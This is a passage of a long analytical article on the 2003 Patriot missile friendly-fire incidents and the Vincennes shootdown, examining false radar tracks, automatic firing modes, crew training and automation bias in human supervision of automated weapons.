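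## The F-16 and F/A-18 incidents that followed

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. The radars still tracked friendly aircraft, and the computers still showed missiles that did not exist. Over the next ten days, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery, and Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18.

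### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

Fighter pilots get a warning when a radar locks on to their aircraft, and over Iraq that radar was often a Patriot's. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, an article that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes pilots who dropped chaff, turned hard and called AWACS radar planes to get a battery to break its lock. Many of them thought Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile.

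According to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16 on 25 March, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Trench Art dates the incident a day earlier. The missile, an American anti-radiation weapon called a HARM, hit the radar without hurting anyone. About two days before the F-16 incident, a Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile.

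The Defense Science Board describes the target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", and the Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known whose radar it was. Another F-16 pilot said without apology that this was "one radar they can't target us with any more". His remark is good evidence of how pilots felt about Patriot, but not of what the attacking pilot knew.

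What the battery did is less certain. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported, without naming a source, that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. The reporter also took an Army briefing's warning against "autonomous fire units" as advice against automatic operation, although for Patriot "autonomous" normally means cut off from the battalion. If the crew had left their consoles, nobody there could have stopped an automatic launch. In none of the accounts did the battery launch, perhaps because its launchers were on standby or because the automatic setting covered only ballistic missiles.

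*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a summary of a CBS "60 Minutes" report, says that three of 12 Patriot uses were attacks on friendly targets. That is right only if a radar lock counts as an attack.

### False missiles in Kuwait and Jordan

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Dallas television station KTVT, gives the most detailed account of what Patriot crews were seeing. Riggs travelled with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which later shot down the F/A-18. In Kuwait before the invasion, he repeatedly saw false missile tracks appear on the unit's screens. Once, soldiers were looking at the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

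Riggs told "60 Minutes" that some of these tracks matched no object and others were friendly American aircraft. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

Riggs quotes an internal Army document, which had briefly appeared on a public website, about a Patriot battery in Jordan that had trouble with false tracks before the invasion. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and according to the document, doing so could have minimised the problem. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, the Pentagon's review of missile incidents in the 1991 war, records that Patriots fired at false targets then too.

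Hawley blames the fratricides partly on naive trust in the system, but this battalion's soldiers were trying to work out for themselves how to tell a false track from a real one. When a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war on 20 March, a soldier in the control station wondered at first whether the missile was real.

### The night of 2 April

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another pilot from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk were flying F/A-18s near Karbala, about 80 km south of Baghdad. They were over the Karbala Gap, a chokepoint on the route to the capital. Intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads. The battalion's Echo Battery had crossed into Iraq with the invasion force to protect a helicopter base near Najaf.

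The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised Central Command's findings on the shootdown. One battery first identified an incoming missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front reported a missile too, and its operators concluded that it was coming at them and the troops they were defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

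Riggs had left the battalion by then, but Army sources told him what Echo's crew saw. The symbol looked unlike any false track they had seen. Several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile, and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. The crew had learned to be suspicious of false tracks, but this one passed their checks.

The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The crew could have called up more data on the track, including its speed, but the missiles launched before anyone could read it.

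According to MIT Technology Review, the weapons were two PAC-3s. Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that US crews also fired four PAC-3s at two Iraqi missiles, so firing two at each target was apparently normal. Hawley writes that the PAC-3's seeker had no ballistic missile to find and found the F/A-18 instead. According to Trench Art, White detected the missile and tried to dodge it. The track disappeared from the Patriot screens as it would have after a successful shot, and the crews celebrated. Searchers recovered White's body from a lake on 12 April.

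His wingman was nearly shot down too. About 100 miles (160 km) to the south, the battalion's Alpha Battery was watching the second F/A-18 as an unknown track when its symbol changed to that of a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo and held fire to examine the flight data.

### Why the standby arrangement failed

Commanders had wanted a second look before a launch, but they had attached it to the launchers, and the mistake was in the track.

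Keeping the launchers on standby also made the order to ready them likely to come at the worst moment. An officer has little reason to give that order until a threat appears, and by then a track that meets the computer's criteria is probably already in the queue. In automatic mode, the system then needs only a ready launcher to fire. The operator override time may not have helped, because if the track had joined the queue while the launchers were on standby, some or all of that time had probably run out before the order came.

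The tactical director was at battalion, away from the batteries that were in automatic mode. His order had two effects, and he had to remember both. Hawley thinks he either did not know about the setting or forgot it in the rush.

Leaving the launchers at ready in automatic mode would have been no better, because the battery would have fired sooner. Semi-automatic mode would have given the crew a moment to check the track's speed and path before firing. They might still have fired, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire after asking other units for confirmation and getting none.

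Central Command's account differs. According to The Washington Post's summary, it said the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley and Riggs both describe an order about launchers, and neither says that anyone ordered a shot. Riggs published his version 13 years before Hawley, though both may draw on people involved in the same investigation. Most likely, Central Command treated an order that released two missiles as an order to launch them. The accounts therefore disagree about whether people decided to fire, since in Hawley's and Riggs's versions they did not know that their order had released the missiles.

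### What the Patriot radars had detected

The accounts also disagree about whether the track was the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, a long-standing critic of Patriot from outside the Army, offered a technical explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*.

| Account | What the track was | What supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command, in The Washington Post | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | A full military investigation | No explanation of how a plane looked like a much faster missile |
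| Riggs | The F/A-18, displayed as a missile | His own observation of similar errors in Kuwait, plus Army sources | He was not there on 2 April, and his sources are unnamed |
| Hawley | A false track caused by electromagnetic interference | His study of the fratricides for the Army | He states the cause without giving the data |
| Postol | A false track made by another radar's pulses bouncing off an aircraft | Calculations of what the radars could produce | No recordings from the night |

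A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. In Postol's mechanism, two nearby Patriot radars in the same operating mode track the same aircraft. Some of the second radar's pulses bounce off the aircraft toward the first radar and arrive slightly later than the first radar's own echoes. The first radar's computer treats each one as an echo of its own pulse and calculates that there is a second object farther away in the same direction. Postol calls this false object a ghost target.

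In his example, the delay is 0.1 milliseconds, during which a radio wave travels 30 km. The radar halves this distance, as it does for any echo's round trip, and so places the ghost about 15 km beyond the aircraft. An aircraft 20 km from the radar and 10 km up would produce a ghost 35 km away and 17.5 km up, which is higher than a fighter normally flies.

To look like a missile, the ghost must also descend. It can do so if the delay between the two radars' pulses shrinks. If the delay shortened by 6 microseconds every second (an illustrative figure, not Postol's), the ghost would approach the radar at about 900 m/s. Postol calculates that, for certain altitudes and distances between radars, a ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of an Iraqi short-range missile.

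Postol's account would also explain why a real aircraft was there to be hit, whereas Hawley treats its presence as a coincidence, calling the F/A-18 "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". If the aircraft created the ghost and lay between it and the radar, an interceptor heading toward the ghost would fly roughly toward the aircraft. A ghost approaching along that line would also seem to be aimed at the radar, and Echo's screen showed the impact point at Echo's position. This is an inference from the geometry, and a battery near the front was also a plausible target for a real missile.

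The reports from two batteries are harder for Postol to explain. Each radar would place a ghost beyond the aircraft on its own line of sight, so batteries in different places should have reported missiles in different places. The battalion's computer would have had to merge them into one. John Pike, of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, thought something like that had happened, telling Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that the computer became confused. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, released in December 2004, mentions software changes to improve the "correlation of airborne objects" (matching reports from different radars). This fits Pike's explanation but does not establish that the fault occurred on 2 April.

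Postol also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, since they had locked on to targets whose paths were very different from those of the targets they were sent to hit. White's loss may be an example. The Tornado's loss is a poor example because, according to the British findings, the computer was tracking the real aircraft, and the interceptor, an older type called the PAC-2, went where the computer sent it. Postol had earlier suggested, in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that the problem might lie in how Patriot interpreted IFF signals. No account attributes White's death to his transponder. If the track was a ghost, a working transponder might not have protected him, because his replies came from a different place from where the computer had located the supposed missile.

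According to Riggs's sources, the battalion's display showed a second target, marked unknown, alongside the supposed missile. This was more likely the wingman's jet than White's, because the same sources describe the wingman's jet as an unknown track that later became a missile. If it was White's, the system was showing the ghost and the real aircraft separately, as Hawley's explanation requires. Riggs also says in one place that the Tornado was displayed as a ballistic missile and in another that it was displayed as a cruise missile. The British inquiry found that it was displayed as neither.

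Interference is the best-supported explanation, because this battalion had been seeing false tracks for weeks and Hawley had studied the incidents for the Army. How the interference arose is much less certain. Recordings might have shown the cause, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The Defense Science Board wrote that in such incidents there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

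Interference would also have made the batteries' agreement much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a battery is 50 times more likely to report a missile when there is one than when there isn't. Two independent reports then multiply the odds of a real missile by 2,500, but if the same interference caused both reports, the second adds nothing. The war averaged about one missile for every 4,600 friendly sorties. Starting from those odds, two independent reports give a 35 percent chance that the missile is real, and two reports with a shared cause give about 1 percent. By the earlier thresholds, only the 35 percent chance is high enough to justify firing at a conventional missile. For a chemical missile, 1 percent is about enough, and the crews had been warned of chemical missiles.

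### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a formal written reprimand from a general. The board found that he had enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement, and faulted him for not doing so. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He argues that the crews in both fratricides did what their training and commanders had taught them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

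The missiles' flight was probably short. At the 1,000 m/s used in the earlier example, an interceptor would take 15 seconds to reach a jet 15 km away. In that time the director would have had to realise that missiles he had not meant to launch were in the air, start to doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and have someone abort both missiles.

Whether the evidence existed depends partly on what the system was tracking. If it was tracking the F/A-18, the data might have shown an aircraft's speed. If it was tracking a ghost that moved like a missile, the data would have supported the launch. Alpha's officers held fire after looking more closely at the wingman's track, which suggests that such an error could be found in the data, but they had more time.

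The director's order is easier to criticize than his failure to abort, which is what the board faulted. He gave the order without knowing what it would do, and it was his job to know which mode his batteries were in. The commanders who combined standby launchers with automatic mode share the blame. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. If that covered the director, nobody acted on the board's recommendation.

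### Losing the authority to fire

Riggs reports that before the shootdown a battalion could launch without higher approval. Hawley writes that the Air Force then took away all of Patriot's authority to engage, even in self-defence, so a unit could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Trench Art describes narrower measures, with commanders barring crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and telling pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF. Both sets of restrictions may have applied, perhaps at different times.

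The withdrawal apparently did not reach every battery at once. On 3 April, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at the same time. The battery had lost contact with the battalion, and Riggs's sources say it still had authority to fire in that situation. Its officers held fire because they no longer trusted the system, and they believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Burnham reported in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that General Michael Moseley, who commanded the coalition's air forces, said on 5 April that commanders had taken every measure to avoid friendly fire. Requiring air commanders' approval for each shot protected aircraft, but Hawley thinks it took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. An Army briefing slide that Postol reproduces gives an idea of how long a headquarters needed. It allows about 40 seconds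 for an Al Samoud missile to clear the horizon and appear on the data network, 20 to get a good track, and 40 to assess it and send a warning. Those 100 seconds were for warning troops, not for approving a shot, but they already exceed the roughly 90 seconds crews had to detect and engage a FROG-7.

The restriction did no harm in the end, because no more ballistic missiles came for Patriot to shoot at, but nobody knew that on 2 April. Patriot had made all nine of its successful engagements in the 13 days from 20 March to 1 April. If Iraq had kept firing at that rate, about 12 more missiles would have threatened defended areas in the remaining 17 days of the war. Without the restriction, and at the earlier rate of mistakes, Patriot would have shot at two or three more friendly aircraft in the same period. The Iraqi army was losing ground quickly, so 12 is probably too high. Still, a commander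 who expected even a few chemical missiles was accepting a serious risk to save those aircraft.

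## What a supervising crew can catch

On 2 April 2003, two batteries of the same Patriot battalion each saw a false ballistic missile track on their screens. Echo Battery's system fired and killed the pilot Nathan White. Alpha Battery's officers, who were watching his wingman's jet, examined the flight data and held fire. The two crews had the same equipment, similar training and the same weeks of experience with false tracks, so a Patriot crew could catch this kind of error in some circumstances.

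Once the computer runs the engagement, the operator's main remaining job is to catch its errors. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, a guide for Army trainers, describe a "Catch-22" in supervisory control. Designers automate a task because the computer does it better than a person, then leave a person to notice when the computer is wrong, which works only if the person can tell.

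### What the job demands

To catch a wrong classification, an operator has to be paying attention when the track appears, perhaps after many uneventful hours. He also needs some knowledge of the airspace that doesn't come from the computer's classification, because otherwise he has nothing to check it against. He has to know what kinds of mistakes the computer makes, and he needs time to act on a doubt, either before the launch or during the interceptor's flight.

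| What the crew needed | Tornado, 23 March | F/A-18, 2 April | Wingman's F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Saw the symbol and radioed other units | Saw the symbol and checked it | Saw the symbol and checked it |
| An independent picture | Radio only, no data link | Reports from other batteries, possibly with the same fault | Flight data behind the symbol |
| Knowledge of the computer's errors | Little | Weeks of false tracks | Weeks of false tracks |
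| Time | About a minute, probably more | Seconds | More than Echo had |

In all three cases the crew was watching the right track, so inattention doesn't explain either shootdown. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The crews in both shootdowns perceived the track but misunderstood it.

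An independent picture is the hardest thing for a crew to get. Echo's crew looked at the symbol, the launch point and the impact point, but Patriot's computer had produced all three from the same track. Alpha's officers looked at flight data, which is closer to what the radar measured. Even flight data might not have exposed a ghost of the kind Postol describes, whose speed and descent match a missile's. A report from another kind of sensor, such as an airborne radar, would have been a better test.

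### How watching a computer changes the operator

Three problems recur in research on supervisory control: people stop paying attention, lose touch with the task, and accept the computer's answer too easily. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reviewed this research for the Army.

Even highly motivated people find it difficult to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, according to a 1982 book by Davies and Parasuraman. Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log, but an operator can fill it in without thinking about the entries. In 2003 one battery accounted for five of the 11 US engagements, so most Patriot crews went through the war without firing.

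Patriot reduces this problem because the system detects the object and puts a symbol on the screen. An operator whose attention has drifted will probably notice a new missile symbol and a countdown, but is less likely to notice something odd about the symbol, since no alarm sounds for that. The half-hour limit therefore weakens the case for relying on operators to spot mistakes more than the case for relying on them to spot missiles.

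Loss of familiarity takes longer to develop. An operator who no longer does the task by hand is slower to recognise an abnormal situation and to take over. Over months or years he may also lose the skills needed to do so, as pilots do when they rely heavily on the autopilot. Crew members talk to each other less when the computer does the work, so they may coordinate poorly when they suddenly have to.

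Patriot officers had also lost skills because they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to an Army briefing that Government Executive described in July 2003. The briefing said that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied", and that past exercises in the region had shown that too few aircraft could be positively identified. Crews therefore had less practice with aircraft when they needed it to make up for weak identification equipment.

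Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. They treat the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission. That description fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown, because in Hawley's and Riggs's accounts nobody knowingly ordered a shot at White's aircraft.

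Much of the vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. They call relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting useful automation "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who remain. A crew's misuse may result from abuse by the people who designed the system and trained the crew, which is what the Army's own psychologists concluded about Patriot.

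### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defence branch. He had read the boards of inquiry's findings and thought that human performance was part of the problem. In an email that reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory, he asked how a crew could become vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley told his director that he had expected something like the shootdowns ever since the Army first used Patriot's automatic mode.

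Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. The boards had already reconstructed the two nights, and he wanted to know how the branch had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. The team briefed Vane in October.

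Hawley's 2007 review explains a diagram of causes that begins with Patriot's design. The developers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They paid little attention to what that remaining work was, whether people could do it, how to train them for it, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

Patriot had misclassified targets in operational tests before the war, but crews either never heard about it or changed little when they did. The system's apparent success in 1991 had persuaded its users that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The branch's culture, in Hawley's words, emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

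Training then made the problem worse. Air defence units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, by having them repeat a routine until they could perform it smoothly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The units' evaluations measured how well crews performed the drills, so the crews and their commanders believed the crews were ready.

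The chain ends with inexperienced soldiers in the battery and battalion control stations who accepted the computer's output. Hawley's team put little blame on them and traced their errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

### What "certified" meant

According to people whom Hawley and Mares interviewed, the entry-level certificate for a Patriot crew amounted to a "learners permit". A certified crew could handle a normal situation, in which everything was what it appeared to be, but ordinary exercises prepared it poorly for anything else. Hawley and Mares say that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognise it and act on what they know is coming.

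Drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein, they argue that when time is short, experienced people recognise a pattern, recall what worked before, and imagine how it would work in the present case, rather than listing and comparing options. This is fast, but it depends on the patterns a person has seen. A crew that had seen only real or simulated missiles would mistake a convincing false track for a missile, and more experience of that kind would make them more confident but no more accurate.

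Crews would need practice with the computer's mistakes as well as its successes, and Raytheon's trainer could not offer this in Kuwait. Hawley and Mares also warn against training only on the mistakes of 2003, because the next war will probably produce different ones. They want operators to expect that the system will sometimes be wrong in ways they cannot predict.

It is uncertain how long a crew needs to develop this expertise. Hawley and Mares quote the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that turning a novice into an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. The estimate includes schooling and on-the-job practice, and is a rule of thumb, not a measurement of Patriot crews. A crew that spent four hours a week on simulated air battles would need 24 years to reach 5,000 hours.

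Hawley writes that the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews after the 1991 war. When his team visited Patriot units after 2003, it found high turnover, as he reported in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Fighting two wars caused some of this turnover, but much of it came from the Army's ordinary practice of moving people between jobs. A unit could therefore improve its training and still lose its best operators before they became experts.

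### Why nobody raised the alarm

From the mid-1980s, specialists in the Army's MANPRINT programme assessed how well soldiers could use each new system. After the Vigilance project, an Army official asked Hawley how 20 years of this work on Patriot had missed what his team was finding. Hawley read the old reports and found no discussion of supervisory control or of inadequate training for it.

The assessments had concentrated on displays, controls and symbols, and had relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. Operators can report that a symbol is hard to read, but they can't easily identify what they have failed to understand about a new system because, as Hawley puts it, they "don't know what they don't know". The specialists continued to treat Patriot as a manually operated system, while each upgrade gave more of the work to the computer. When tests did show operators making mistakes,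 officials usually called them isolated training problems to fix later, and never fixed most of them.

The Army had relevant research before the 2003 invasion. The Army Research Institute published Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* in 1994. One of the lead technical specialists on the 2003 inquiry told Hawley that his 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened".

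### How strong the explanation is

Hawley's team offered a broad explanation but did not test it. The team worked backwards from two failures, and Hawley had forecast such failures a decade earlier, so he was likely to find what he had predicted. The crews in nine successful engagements also had the same training, culture and personnel practices. A study that starts from failures can't establish how often crews trained this way would make a mistake, or how many mistakes better training would have prevented.

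Two parts of the explanation fit the 2003 evidence less well than the rest. The lieutenant who fired on the Tornado queried its IFF and radioed other units, which is more checking than "without question" suggests. The battalion that shot down White had been suspicious of false tracks since before the invasion. These crews trusted the computer too much, though not blindly, and they lacked a check that could have shown them it was wrong.

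Better evidence for Hawley's view came in 2006, when different soldiers made many of the same mistakes in a test of new Patriot software with no enemy present. The errors of 2003 were therefore not limited to the two crews who made them.

The project's best-known conclusion is Hawley's claim that poor training turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". If a crew always agrees with the computer, the system fires at the same targets in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode. The operator only delays firing and can be held responsible afterwards. Hawley says the US military's requirement for "positive human control" has sometimes meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

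Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Alpha's officers had the same training as the rest of their battalion, but they stopped a shot. An untrained operator may also disagree with the computer at random, which a fully automatic system would never do. The claim is most accurate for a crew with no independent information, because even an expert would then have little reason to overrule the screen. Hawley has also become less confident about the remedy, and writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of job.

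### Evidence from experiments

Experiments can compare people working with and without an automated aid, or with better and worse aids, but the 2003 record doesn't allow such comparisons. Hawley and colleagues report a finding by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. This bears directly on Patriot. People who use a reliable aid learn that checking it is a waste of effort, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had seen the system succeed against a ballistic missile the night before.

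That success was weak evidence of how well the system classified anti-radiation missiles. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a capable automated car went on to trust other cars that might be less capable. Patriot's operators could have made the same mistake within a single system, since its warnings for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles appeared on the same screen.

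Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the experiment closest to the identification problem. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a computer or a human analyst. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were somewhat averse to the computer's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider research, in which a little familiarity produces overconfidence.

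A newly certified Patriot operator, who knows how to run the system but has rarely seen it fail, may be at the most dangerous point on that curve. But the participants were members of the public whose wrong answers put no lives at risk, and the study measured their general knowledge of AI rather than their skill with one weapon. The study is better evidence that limited knowledge can increase trust than of how large the effect would be in a control station.

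Neither training nor motivation removes the problem. Kahn and colleagues find that the design of an aircraft's controls contributes to automation bias even among airline pilots, who have far more practice than Patriot crews. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These drivers had no special training, but they stopped watching the road even though they were risking their own lives.

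In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings argued against high levels of automation in time-critical work such as military command and control, because conditions change and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. Her argument is persuasive for a track like the Tornado, where the crew probably could have waited. It is harder to apply to a missile that leaves an operator 12 seconds, because an operator who takes an active part in the decision may make it too late.

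Switching control between operator and computer may preserve some of the operator's skill. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people performed better when a task moved between person and computer than when it stayed with one of them. A Patriot crew could practise engagements in semi-automatic mode during quiet periods. This would help with loss of familiarity, but it wouldn't give the crew new information about a doubtful track.

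### Trusting the machine too little

An operator who distrusts the computer can also cause deaths by stopping it from firing at a real missile. Hawley's warning about operators who interfere too much matters most in a saturation attack, when questioning one valid track leaves less time for the next.

Telling crews to be more suspicious in 2003 would not necessarily have saved lives. Suppose they had stopped both of the wrong shots, but also some good ones. On the earlier figures, a wrong shot means 10 deaths and a conventional ballistic missile that gets through means 28. Preventing both mistakes would have saved 20 lives, while the nine real missiles threatened 252. The added suspicion would therefore have saved lives overall only if the crews stopped fewer than about 8 percent of the good shots.

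If the missiles had carried chemical warheads, each causing 1,000 deaths, the limit would have been about 0.2 percent, or one good shot in 450. This assumes that an interceptor is as likely to hit a missile as an aircraft. If it were less likely to hit a missile, wrongly stopping a shot would cause fewer deaths on average. Iraq's missiles turned out to be conventional, but the crews had been told to expect chemical ones.

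Hawley argues that trust should depend on the situation, and that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system. A crew should double-check a single track descending near a friendly air base. In a raid by dozens of missiles, most of the tracks will be real, and the crew will usually be right to let the computer work.

A false raid can look like a real one. The day after White's death, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the officers held fire because they had stopped trusting the system. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Lee and Moray in which trust was slow to recover after automation had failed. The officers' distrust was one day old and happened to be correct, but they would have had the same reason to hold fire if Iraq had fired 15 real missiles that night.

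## Misidentifications in which a person chose to fire

The loss of the Tornado counts against relying on a human decision to fire as a safeguard, because a lieutenant chose to fire after consulting other units. The safeguard seems an obvious response to Nathan White's death, since the battalion that killed him apparently never meant to launch. Three other cases test it further. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and another hit a US Navy jet in 2024, both on the captain's decision. Kuwaiti forces destroyed three US fighters in 2026, and early reports point to a fighter pilot.

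### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

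Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly from 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. The aircraft climbed steadily inside a commercial air corridor and answered IFF only in Mode 3, which civilian aircraft use. But Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

The crew came to believe that the airliner was an F-14. The identification supervisor saw one reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His IFF console picked up replies from a distance that he had to set by hand, and that setting did not move with the track. He had set it to the airfield, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen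 in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

About a minute later, an officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

Then the tactical information coordinator, whose console showed the aircraft climbing, began reporting that it was descending. According to General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, the coordinator reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed from 11,230 to 12,950 feet, or nearly 300 feet per mile, as it came in from 16 miles to 10. Crist accepted a medical team's explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects information that conflicts with what he already believes.

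The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the report that the aircraft was descending. He could have seen from the console in front of him that it was wrong, but he trusted the people he worked with and later said he "had no reason to doubt them". Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The matching reports from two Patriot batteries in 2003 had the same weakness.

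Rogers could not easily check the altitude himself, because the large screens did not show it in real time. He was also directing the gun battle. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books fell off the desks.

### How long Rogers had, and who agreed with him

Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Crist judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, after the aircraft had come within about ten miles. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and they agreed on condition that he warn it first. He held off at 20 miles because the aircraft was not using the radar he expected from an attacker.

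His ship and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14" on a military frequency, and an airline pilot would not have taken these as meant for him. Fogarty found that the warnings ships used in the Gulf did not clearly identify which aircraft they were meant for.

Whether Rogers could have waited depends on the weapons he expected. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles to attack. At the airliner's 383 knots, and with the interceptor from the earlier worked example, a launch 70 seconds later would still have intercepted it in time. But Rogers thought F-14s could also carry missiles, some with a range of up to 13 miles, and Crowe judged that Rogers was close to the last point at which he could use his own missiles.

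Rogers turned the firing key, and the missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order before pressing his own button, so the system did not launch by itself. One Phalanx gun was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting that kept it from shooting. Several people had to act before the missiles were launched, but they all relied on the same identification. The admiral who had agreed to the engagement knew only what the crew of the Vincennes told him.

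Operators on the Sides, 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them took it for a passenger flight. They said they told their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft harmless, partly because he doubted that an F-14 was much of a danger to ships, but nobody passed that judgement to Rogers.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. In the Tornado case, the computer was wrong about the track and the crew accepted its answer. Here the computer's data was good, but people believed a mistaken account instead. Under the hypothetical Aegis doctrine statement given earlier, the system would not have fired at Flight 655. It might have fired under a statement written for enemy aircraft, because the crew had already marked the track as an assumed enemy.

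Aegis still contributed to the error. Crowe said that nobody had advertised it as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and he recommended clearer displays, including an indicator on the large screen showing whether a contact was ascending or descending.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". Crowe's first public account had repeated the crew's mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had described the airliner as diving and outside its normal corridor.

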